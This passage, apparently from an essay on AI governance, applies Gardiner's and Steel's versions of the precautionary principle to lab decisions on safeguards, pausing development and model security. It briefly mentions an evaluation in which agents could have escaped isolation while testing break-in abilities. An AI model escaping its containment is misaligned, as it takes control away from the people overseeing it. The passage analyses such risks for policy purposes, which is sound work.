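|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Met | Met |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures | Largely met, since users kept most of the model's benefits | Disputed, since a pause could give up safety research and other benefits |
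| The other options could end unacceptably | Met, if the model could help make a weapon | Met, but pausing might end unacceptably too |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Some support from tests and experts | Depends on the model and on what rivals would do |

Gardiner's conditions therefore support the safeguards much more clearly than they support a lone pause. The third row is the main difficulty. Maximin recommends pausing only if the worst outcome of a pause is better than the worst outcome of carrying on, and Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether it is.

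The conditions fit the Hugging Face case better. Before the evaluation, nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely the agents were to escape, and stronger isolation would have made the test only slightly less informative. Escape was also a realistic outcome because the evaluation focused on breaking into systems.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein with two requirements. *Consistency* requires that the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* requires preferring, among the precautions that are consistent, those with fewer harmful side effects. Version 2.2 contained a small example of efficiency. If several interim safeguards met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

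Both sides need to apply the same standard to releasing a model and to pausing. If failing to rule out a catastrophe is enough to forbid a release, it is also enough to forbid a pause that might let a careless rival win, which leaves no option to recommend. Requiring positive evidence of danger in every case would avoid this problem, but Opus 4 would then have lacked its safeguards. As the laboratory trial showed, good evidence about biology may not arrive until the model is out of date.

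Steel's approach lets the required evidence vary with the harm and the precaution. Failing to rule out danger can be enough to justify a filter that is easy to add and has few side effects. Stopping a company's research needs stronger evidence, both that the model is dangerous and that stopping would reduce the danger. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. It paused work that did not meet its security requirements while it was still unsure about the danger, and tightened the safeguards further once it had working attacks.

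A company can choose the most efficient safeguard only if an adequate one exists. If the most capable states had reason to steal a model and SL5 was not yet achievable, the company could delay building the model or accept the risk of theft. The case for delay would again depend on whether its rivals also waited.
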